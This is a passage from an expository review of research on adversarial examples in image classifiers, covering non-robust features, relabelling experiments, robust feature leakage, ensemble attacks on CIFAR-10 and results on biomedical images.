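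In both constructed tasks, the networks became brittle as they memorised training examples. Nakkiran's squares network was robust after one epoch and brittle after twenty. In the task that Sanyal and colleagues built from two digits, the network already classified the correctly labelled examples well by iteration 20. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the wrong labels too. However, neither task included an attractive non-robust feature that the network could learn early, so we cannot tell from these results which kind of pattern dominates in photographs.

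Sanyal and colleagues also point to defences that combine early stopping with adversarial training, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness. Both findings agree with late memorisation but are weak evidence about ordinary networks. Adversarial training penalises useful non-robust features from the start, so the damage that appears late may well be an artefact even if most brittleness under ordinary training is not.

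Early stopping also cannot detect every sampling artefact. When logistic regression on the Gaussian task starts with all weights at zero, its first step on the full training set points exactly along the label-weighted sample mean, which is the classifier from the worked example. With one training example, robust accuracy is already 19% after that step, so there is no earlier, robust stage to return to. A network that is brittle from the start of training may have learned useful non-robust features or may simply have had too few examples.

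## Experiments in which brittle features alone predict new images

If a network is still brittle with unlimited training data, a shortage of examples cannot be the cause. In *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where this happens.

### A task that stays brittle with unlimited data

Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The strong feature x₁ equals the label with probability p, and each weak feature is a Gaussian number whose mean lies slightly on the label's side of zero:

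$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Tsipras and colleagues set p to 0.7 and remark that any fixed value between 0.5 and 1 gives similar results. Suppose that p is 0.95, that there are 10,000 weak features, and that η is 0.03. A single weak feature then predicts the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 on the label's side and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

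| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best combination for ordinary inputs | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The best combination of features for ordinary inputs relies mostly on the weak ones. The strong feature changes the odds on a label by a factor of 19, while a typical weak-feature average of 0.03 changes them by a factor of e¹⁸, or about 66 million. Standard training rewards this combination, although it fails almost completely under attack.

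Extra data does not help, because the correlation of 0.03 between each weak feature and the label is a property of the distribution and stays the same however many samples are drawn. The Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues also consists of many weak signals, but its budget was 0.3 and its class mean was 1, so the attacker could not reverse the signal in any pixel. Here the budget is twice the class mean, so the attacker can reverse the weak features. More data can remove brittleness in such tasks only when the class mean is larger than the budget.

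Other classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature contradicts the label and only the weak features support it. Even if all the errors fell on these inputs, the classifier would be wrong on at most a share 20δ of them, so when δ is small it must nearly always follow the weak features there. A shift of 0.06 makes 95% of attacked inputs look exactly like these, except that the weak features are now the misleading ones. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 19δ, or about 2.6% if it is right on 99.87% of ordinary inputs. For p = 0.7, Tsipras and colleagues prove the corresponding bound of (7/3)δ. They also prove that adversarial training on the full distribution produces a linear classifier exactly as accurate as the strong feature, with or without an attack.

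They looked for the same pattern in MNIST by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain level. An ordinary classifier trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels was about as robust as an adversarially trained one. As the researchers added pixels with weaker correlations, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. But the ordinary classifier also gave weight to pixels in the blank background. The researchers suggest that such weights can come from chance correlations in a finite sample, so the classifier may have used sampling artefacts as well as useful non-robust features.

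Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related task in which both classes are Gaussian and the classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. If one coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0025, their weights are 1 and 40. The classifier is right on 98.7% of ordinary inputs, but on only 9% after an L2 perturbation of 0.2, because the attacker moves the coordinate that naturally varies least. According to their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if every variance were larger. For one choice of attack strength, their formula raises the two variances to 1.19 and 0.117, which makes the weights almost equal. Standard accuracy then falls to 86% and robust accuracy rises to 79%. This kind of trade-off is not inevitable, since they also describe a distribution on which some classifier has perfect standard and robust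 accuracy, although ordinary training still finds a brittle one.

### The robustified training set

To test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues edited the training data. They first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, so the numbers that feed into it are the features the network uses. These numbers are the network's representation of the image, g(x).

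For every training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network represented it almost as it represented x:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

They gave the finished image x_r the label of x. The choice of starting image matters because gradient descent changes the patterns that the robust network responds to and, they assume, leaves other patterns roughly as they were. If they had started from x, its brittle patterns would have remained and still predicted the label. A random starting image also has brittle patterns, but these are unrelated to the new label. The researchers also tried starting from random noise, with ten times as many steps.

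They then trained a new network on the finished images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure using the representation from an ordinarily trained network.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
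| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robustified set started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control set started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control set started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The control set shows that rebuilding images by gradient descent does not by itself make a network robust. A weak attack does not explain the robustness either, since accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points when the researchers tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack objective. The network trained on robustified images is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on test images processed the same way,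 and 48.27% on ordinary test images. It therefore lost some robustness to overfitting and some because ordinary photographs differ from processed ones.

The robustified set shows that ordinary training does not make a network brittle on every dataset, so the procedure that produced the set might also be used to cleanse data. The set is weaker evidence about where the brittle patterns in the original photographs come from. An adversarially trained network fits fewer wrong labels than an ordinary one, so a set built from its representation should lack some sampling artefacts as well as useful non-robust features. The gain in robustness could come from losing either.

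The control set is more revealing because its images look like the random starting image, so most of the labels seem wrong to a human. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly, so it had learned predictive patterns that people do not see.

### Training sets that look entirely mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then tested usefulness most directly, by training a new network on relabelled adversarial examples and having it classify ordinary photographs. To make the examples, they perturbed each training image towards a target class with 100 steps of PGD against a normally trained ResNet-50, then labelled the image with that class. They limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

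They chose the targets in two ways. Random relabelling draws the target from all classes with equal probability. Fixed relabelling always assigns an image the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog is labelled "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
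| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories are dogs. If every category has the same number of test images, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores 58%. But training on the relabelled sets does not produce such a classifier, because random relabelling makes all labels equally common and fixed relabelling gives the dog photographs a different label.

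The result for fixed relabelling is more surprising. Every dog in that training set is labelled "frog", so a network could fit the labels perfectly using only the features people can see. Such a network would label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero on the test set. The CIFAR-10 network instead gave the correct answer on 43.7% of test images and the shifted answer on 16.2%, which shows that it had learned to associate labels with both visible and invisible features, and that the association with the invisible ones was stronger.

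The outcome reversed when the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. After fixed relabelling, the new network classified 5.8% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 65.5%. Perturbations of the same size had little effect on the robust network's own predictions, so they carried little information about the target class, and the new network learned from the visible content. The original experiment's success therefore depends on what the first network responds to and not just on the relabelling procedure. The networks trained on relabelled images in the original experiment also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with 55% accuracy after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling, so repeated use of the standard test set is unlikely to have inflated the results.

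### Why sampling artefacts would fail this test

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can learn to label ordinary inputs correctly from a training set in which every label is wrong. With two classes, fixed relabelling changes every label y to −y. A perturbation of 0.06 moves the mean of each weak feature to 0.03 on the side of the new label, while the strong feature still matches the old label 95% of the time. A classifier trained on these data learns to follow the weak features and to treat the strong feature as evidence for the opposite label. On ordinary inputs, the weak features again outweigh the strong one, and the classifier is right 99.4% of the time.

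If the weak features instead have a mean of zero in both classes and match the labels of the first training set only by chance, then, as Engstrom and colleagues argue, a second network would learn features that don't help it classify new images. After random relabelling, it could only guess. After fixed relabelling, its only real information would be the strong feature read backwards, which is right 5% of the time. By this argument, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be about 10% after random relabelling and close to zero after fixed relabelling, but the measured accuracies were 63.3% and 43.7%.

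If perturbations transfer between separately trained networks because the networks share useful features, a design that learns more from one network's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the CIFAR-10 set with fixed relabelling, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. Some designs learned more from this set than others, as measured by accuracy on ordinary test images. When trained normally, the same designs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The pattern held when only attacks that produced the intended wrong class counted as successful. Five designs are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that a set of perturbations which Nakkiran designed not to transfer fits the same trend.

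The experiment with five designs also shows that the later networks learned a pattern in the images, not an encoding of the first network's weights. Such an encoding would help only a network of the same design, but networks with a different structure learned from the perturbations too.

### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

Even if the new networks learn predictive features, those features need not be brittle. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack also shifts robust features slightly towards the target class. After random relabelling, an image's visible content has no relation to its label, so the new network can learn from even a slight shift.

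Engstrom and colleagues accept this and give a small example. Let a robust feature be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the attacker shift it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling reduces the feature's correlation with the labels to zero, and the attack then raises it to as much as 0.1. A network can learn this weak correlation and apply it to ordinary images, where the feature is fully predictive. Under fixed relabelling with two classes, the correlation with the new label starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. The robust feature then still pushes the new network toward wrong answers on the test set, so it cannot account for the correct ones.

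To measure the leakage, Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could verify by calculation that they were robust for an L2 budget of 0.25. He trained a linear model on these features alone and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% with the randomly relabelled set and 6.81% with the fixed relabelling. The second figure is worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage explains about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. It may explain more, since a deep network could extract robust features that a linear model misses. In the control with an adversarially trained network, random relabelling gave 25.2%, which also suggests leakage.

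Leakage also affects the case against the sampling explanation. In the worked example of Schmidt's Gaussian task, a classifier trained on a single example is brittle only because of estimation errors. Yet 58% of its weights have the right sign, so the perturbations made for it contain a faint trace of the true class means. If an experimenter perturbed many more inputs and relabelled them at random, a second classifier trained on them would classify about 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly. With fixed relabelling, it would misclassify almost all of them, because a shift of 0.3 cannot reverse a mean of 1. Random relabelling could therefore succeed even if all brittleness came from a shortage of data. Ilyas and colleagues similarly point out that, in this task, attacked inputs cannot serve as examples of the opposite class as long as a robust classifier exists.

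The 43.7% accuracy for fixed relabelling is therefore the best evidence that CIFAR-10 contains useful non-robust features. Goh himself concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy. They may be more predictive than the figure indicates, since the robust features in that training set pull the network towards wrong answers.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on all 50,000 training images, replaced their labels with its predictions, and discarded the images it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unperturbed images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

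Wallace next trained a small network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he first adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

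Wallace describes all of these results as model distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network even when all of them are wrong. If the first network tends to label green pictures as frogs, the second can learn from a horse on grass labelled "frog" that green suggests frogs, which is often true. In his view, the experiments with adversarial examples are a special case of distillation.

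In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues largely accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation. A second network that copies the first network's features can succeed on new images only if those features predict the labels of new images. Distilling a network that relied on sampling artefacts would produce another network with the same useless features. They also doubt that a large network's behaviour can be recovered from its predictions alone, even with many of them. This works for a linear classifier, which has few degrees of freedom, but Milli and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

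The reply is convincing on this point, because distillation explains how information gets from one network to another but not why the information is correct. Wallace illustrates distillation with a network that had memorised random labels for 32 points in a square. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples of the first, recovered 23 of the 32 labels. Since the labels were random, it had copied what the first network had memorised. But he tested it on the same 32 points, and random labels for new points cannot be predicted. The networks trained by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on images that neither they nor the network they learned from had seen.

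His CIFAR-10 experiment does, however, weaken the inference that a network must have learned brittle features if it succeeds after training on a set that looks entirely mislabelled. The network can instead learn from visible cues in that set, such as a green background. Showing that the features are brittle requires a design in which the visible content points to the wrong answer, such as fixed relabelling.

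### Why learning from perturbations works

A perturbation looks like noise, so how it carries information about a class is not obvious. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out the answer for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is small compared with their squared lengths, as is common in high dimensions. Under this condition, a theorem by Frei and colleagues gives the decision of the fully trained network on an input z as the sign of

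$$f(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\, y_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle,\qquad \lambda_n>0$$

The formula multiplies z by each of the N training images, then adds the results for one class and subtracts those for the other. To raise this score as fast as possible, an attacker moves z in the direction of the sum of all λₙyₙxₙ. The perturbation is therefore a faint blend of the entire training set, with images of the target class added and the others subtracted. A blend of thousands of photographs looks like noise to a person, but it contains what distinguishes the classes on average.

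A second network now trains on the perturbed images with new labels tₙ. Its decision is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\lVert\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\rVert}$$

where λ′ₙ are the second network's own positive weights. The left-hand term is the effect of the visible images and their misleading labels. The right-hand term is the first network's score, scaled by the budget ε. Under random relabelling the visible images mostly cancel, because each has a random sign. The perturbations add up instead, since each one points towards its own label. For a test image that resembles all training images a little, the perturbation term outgrows the visible one by a factor of at least √N, apart from constants. Test images that closely resemble a few particular training images are an exception, and on these the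 wrong labels can win.

The theory is best supported for random relabelling, where robust features can leak. For two classes with every label reversed, Kumano and colleagues must also assume, based on other experiments, that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. They also considered perturbations added to pure noise, so no frog photograph labelled "horse" could happen to show a horse in the background. Their result then holds under milder conditions, and the second network can classify natural images without having been trained on any.

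Later that year, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the condition on the training images. Their result holds for any data distribution, but it requires a hidden layer so wide that each weight barely changes during training. The necessary width grows at least with the square of the input dimension, and that square is more than nine million for a CIFAR-10 image. In their experiments with Gaussian data, about 100 hidden units were enough. A perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of the training images. A network trained on the perturbations alone agrees with the original network on inputs far enough from the decision boundaries, provided that the leading terms of the two networks' scores have the same sign. Larger perturbations, more examples and more dimensions make agreement easier. Kumano and colleagues quote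 test accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10 for learning from mislabelled adversarial examples.

Both papers prove that the second network agrees with the first, which is called distillation, but not that the first network classifies new images correctly. The paper on orthogonal data explicitly leaves open whether the features in a perturbation are robust. If the first network had learned only sampling artefacts, the formula would still hold, and the second network would learn them too. The claim that the perturbations contain useful features therefore still depends on the measured test accuracies. In 2022, Tsilivis and Kempe tried a different approach, which Kumano and colleagues describe as an attempt to separate robust from non-robust features with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn.

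### Biomedical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling experiment on five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network on 32 × 32 pixel images. They perturbed each training image that it classified correctly towards a random class, using 100 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a second network of the same design on the perturbed images, with the target classes as labels.

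Because some diagnoses are much more common than others, the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The networks that had learned only from perturbations did far better than chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The general pattern was the same when the researchers doubled the budget to 8/255.

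The study has no fixed relabelling, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy. The result under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, suggests that they do not account for most of it. The networks trained on perturbations scored essentially zero at the same budget of 4/255, but networks that relied mainly on robust features should have kept some of their accuracy. Adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%.

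Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a network loses when adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. They attribute the drop to the missing features, which is plausible. But Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also fail on rare examples that ordinary networks memorise, so the loss of useful non-robust features may not explain the whole drop.

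The ranking reversed when the researchers tested the networks on images altered by blur, noise, contrast changes or compression. On altered tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. On altered retinal scans, they scored 27.72% and 60.90%. The adversarially trained network was the best on every dataset except chest X-rays. These alterations are not deliberate attacks, yet they removed much of the advantage that the ordinary networks had on clean images. A feature's usefulness is defined for one distribution of images, and a hospital with a different scanner may supply images from another. The researchers did not directly test a change of scanner, since all the alterations were artificial, or check whether training on altered images would close the gap.

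## Perturbations that carry no predictive feature

Fixed relabelling showed that ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 networks shift useful non-robust features, but not that attacks must do so. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient contains whatever distinguishes the class, so PGD will pick up useful features even when other perturbations could cause the same error. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue background, so the gradient plausibly makes the dog picture a little bluer. He set out to find perturbations that contain no such features of the target class.

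### Attacking one network while ten others stay correct

Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. A standard targeted attack lowers only the attacked network's loss on the target class. His attack lowers a sum of two losses:

$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{target}})\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x,\,y)$$

Here f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others, and y is the correct label. The left-hand term falls as f's prediction moves towards "plane", and the right-hand term stays low only while the other ten still predict "dog". The procedure is otherwise PGD.

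Linear classifiers show why this can work. Suppose each classifier's weights are the sum of a shared part s and a part e unique to that classifier. A standard attack on one classifier pushes the input against s + e. The unique parts of the ten other classifiers mostly cancel in the average, so the extra term pushes the input back along s, leaving only the push against e. That push lowers the attacked classifier's score but hardly affects a new classifier, whose unique part is unrelated to e.

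The attack also needs a large private part. In the earlier Gaussian example, each classifier's private part is its estimation error. For a classifier trained on one example, an attack on the error alone lowers an average score of 10,000 by about 12,000, so it usually succeeds. For one trained on 25 examples, it lowers the score by only about 2,400 and fails.

Nakkiran could easily fool his networks using only sensitivities that other networks did not share, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2. He counted a transfer as successful when a newly trained ResNet18 from outside the ensemble also gave the target class. He then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment, training a new network on the perturbed images with each label moved to the next class.

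| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | After relabelled training: accuracy on true labels | After relabelled training: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on the ensemble attack's images learned from the content people can see. It labelled real dogs "frog" because the dogs in its training images had that label. Under the L∞ attack, the visible content had more influence than the invisible patterns even with ordinary PGD, by 40.4% to 23.7%. In the original experiment, the invisible patterns had more influence, by 43.7% to 16.2%. The strength of the useful-feature effect evidently depends on details such as the budget, the number of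 attack steps and the network.

A score of 2.5% does not quite prove that the perturbations contain no features. The extra term also rewards changes that raise the other ten networks' confidence in "dog", so the attack may add brittle evidence for the correct class. A network that learns to associate this evidence with "frog" will do worse on real dogs. Random relabelling avoids this problem because extra evidence for the original class has no relation to a random label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that in this version of the experiment, training on ordinary PGD images gave 62.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, while training on ensemble-attack images gave 11.3%, barely better than guessing.

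The private patterns are also not sampling artefacts in any simple sense. All eleven of Nakkiran's networks learned from the same training images and differed only in their random starting weights. If they had all learned the same accidental pattern from those images, it would have counted as shared across the ensemble, and the attack would have avoided it. The experiment therefore shows that networks have bugs, but not that a shortage of data caused them.

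In reply, Ilyas and colleagues maintained the narrower claim that adversarial examples will not disappear as developers fix the bugs in their models. This is true if even one other source of adversarial examples remains. The revised version of their paper cites Nakkiran's construction as an example of a perturbation that exploits no useful feature. Nakkiran also derived a new threat from the features that standard PGD finds. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class and leaves the labels correct, no one inspecting the training set would notice the changes, but a network trained on it should learn to call cats birds and dogs deer. Relabelling the classes in the original experiment gives an expected rate of 43.7% for these errors.

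### The dispute over definitions

The two sides agreed less about what a non-robust feature is. The formal definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Nakkiran objects that every distribution then has useful non-robust features, because for any robust feature, one can define a second function that matches it on all natural inputs and is fragile everywhere else.

His black and white squares illustrate the point. The robust feature is +1 for a white image and −1 for a black one. Suppose the second function gives the same answer, but with its sign reversed if any colour value in the image is more than 1.1 from zero. The pixel noise never pushes a colour value past this limit, so the two functions agree on every image the distribution can produce. But each image has 3,072 values, and at least one of them is almost always within 0.001 of the limit, so a perturbation of 0.001 is almost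 always enough to reverse the second function. That function therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though Nakkiran designed the task to have none.

Goh reached a similar objection from real data. He considered linear features, which are weighted sums aᵀx of the pixels, divided by their standard deviation over the data. For these, the correlation with the label under attack splits into two terms:

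$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right side is the feature's usefulness. In the fraction, ‖a‖_* is the most that an attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget. For L2, this is the length of a. The denominator, ‖a‖_Σ, is the standard deviation of the sum over natural images. A direction in which natural images hardly vary is therefore fragile, because even a small push is large relative to the natural variation.

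Goh measured how robust and how useful features were for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the independent directions in which the images vary. Directions made of fine detail were less robust and less useful than the others, and none was both fragile and strongly predictive. He could still construct useful non-robust features by combining directions. One way was to add up many weak, fragile directions, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The other was to mix a useless feature into a good one.

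Mixing a small amount of a fragile, unpredictive feature into a robust one can make the result non-robust. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, while an unrelated feature has no correlation with the label and an attacker can shift it by 5. A mixture with weights 0.9 and 0.436 still has a variance of 1. Its usefulness is 0.81, but an L2 attacker can shift it by about 2.2, so its correlation under attack is about −1.4. The mixture meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature and the attacker shifts it almost entirely through the unrelated one.

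Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this, but answer that their experiments rule it out. If a feature were such a mixture, perturbing a dog towards "frog" would change the useless part, and the robust part would still indicate a dog. A network trained on the result with the label "frog" would then associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test set, but the networks in the original experiment did not fail. Goh makes the same observation and says that finding a definition that separates the two cases is an open problem.

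This answer is sound, and it also rules out the reversed-sign function for squares, which a network is unlikely to learn. But it replaces the definition of a useful pattern with a test of whether a second network can learn the pattern from perturbed images and apply it to natural ones. Usefulness then depends on the second network and how it learns.

### What share of perturbations are bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures how strongly a perturbation made for one network affects others. The researchers train four more networks of the same design from different random seeds and average their outputs. They measure how far this average moves between the original image and the perturbed one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then divide by the typical distance between natural images of the two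 classes. If a dog image is perturbed to be classified as a frog, a score near 1 means that the perturbation moves the average output about as far as replacing the dog with a real frog would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the attacked network, and the researchers call it an adversarial bug.

They applied this to a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps of targeted PGD, and scored only the attacks that succeeded. They also tested a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that keeps the loss low even after the worst small change to the network's weights. In the table, a perturbation counts as a bug if its score is below 0.10.

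| L∞ budget | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: bugs | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful perturbations of the ordinary network are bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none are at 8/255. These shares depend on the cut-off for counting a perturbation as a bug. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 is 23.1%. The researchers expect a continuous range of cases.

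The decline reflects which perturbations PGD finds at larger budgets, not how many bugs exist. Any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so the number of bugs cannot fall as the budget grows. Nakkiran's attack used a budget of 8/255 and found a non-transferring perturbation for nearly every image. The same network can therefore have both weaknesses on the same image, whichever one PGD finds.

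The SAM columns directly test the reply to Nakkiran, because SAM removed more than half of the bugs at the smaller budgets. Robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but the gain had vanished by 5/255. The smallest L∞ perturbation that shifts the shared features averaged 0.013, or about 3/255, for both the ordinary network and the SAM network, and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. Suppressing bugs therefore protects against very small perturbations but leaves the useful features as fragile as before.

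Adversarial training changed both the network's accuracy under attack and the share of successful attacks that were bugs. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of images correctly, and 36.6% of the successful attacks on it were bugs. That share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

Random changes to an image usually undo a bug. The researchers perturbed images with a budget of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Images perturbed by PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images from the ensemble attack kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. However, the ensemble attack was not designed to withstand these changes, and one that was might find sturdier bugs.

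The score has the same limitation as Nakkiran's experiment. All five networks share a design and a training set, so if they all learn the same accidental pattern from that set, the pattern counts as a feature of the data. The measured share of bugs is best read as the share of perturbations that depend on a single training run. Only the relabelling experiments provide evidence on whether the remaining perturbations exploit true regularities.

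### Networks that learn without labels

Every network discussed so far learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether such networks are a fair test of a feature's usefulness. The argument starts from backdoor attacks, in which someone stamps a meaningless pattern on training images of one class. The pattern then predicts the label very well, and the network learns to treat it as a sign of the class. The researchers propose that a useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

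Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built a robust training set from the representations of an adversarially trained network and a non-robust one from those of an ordinary network. On each set they trained networks with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture alike, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They then used the labels to train a linear classifier on each network's representation, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

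The methods differ in overall performance, so the researchers divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images. They then took the lowest ratio among the three methods and supervised training. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original supervised experiments, networks trained on the robust and non-robust datasets had been about equally accurate on natural images.

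The gap is real, but its explanation is less dramatic than the title suggests. In the non-robust set, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label. A method that fills in patches or removes noise learns to represent that visible content, since a faint perturbation contributes almost nothing to the task. The labels come in only at the end, when the representation may already have lost the perturbation. A low score then shows that these methods fail to capture the perturbation, which may still predict labels well.

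An experiment in the other direction is harder to explain in this way. The researchers started from random noise, built non-robust sets from the three methods that train without labels, and trained a supervised network on each set. Although the supervised network had labels, it reached only 18.71% with the set from contrastive learning, 14.07% with diffusion and 12.02% with masked image modelling. A contrastive network reached 60.02% on the contrastive set. So networks trained without labels have brittle patterns of their own, which are of little use to a supervised network. The patterns are not always specific to one method, as the set from masked image modelling was about equally useful to its own method (22.19%) and to contrastive learning (21.65%).

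Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture. This depends partly on what the attack targets. Attacking the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while pushing the image's representation away from the original lowered it to 33.20%.

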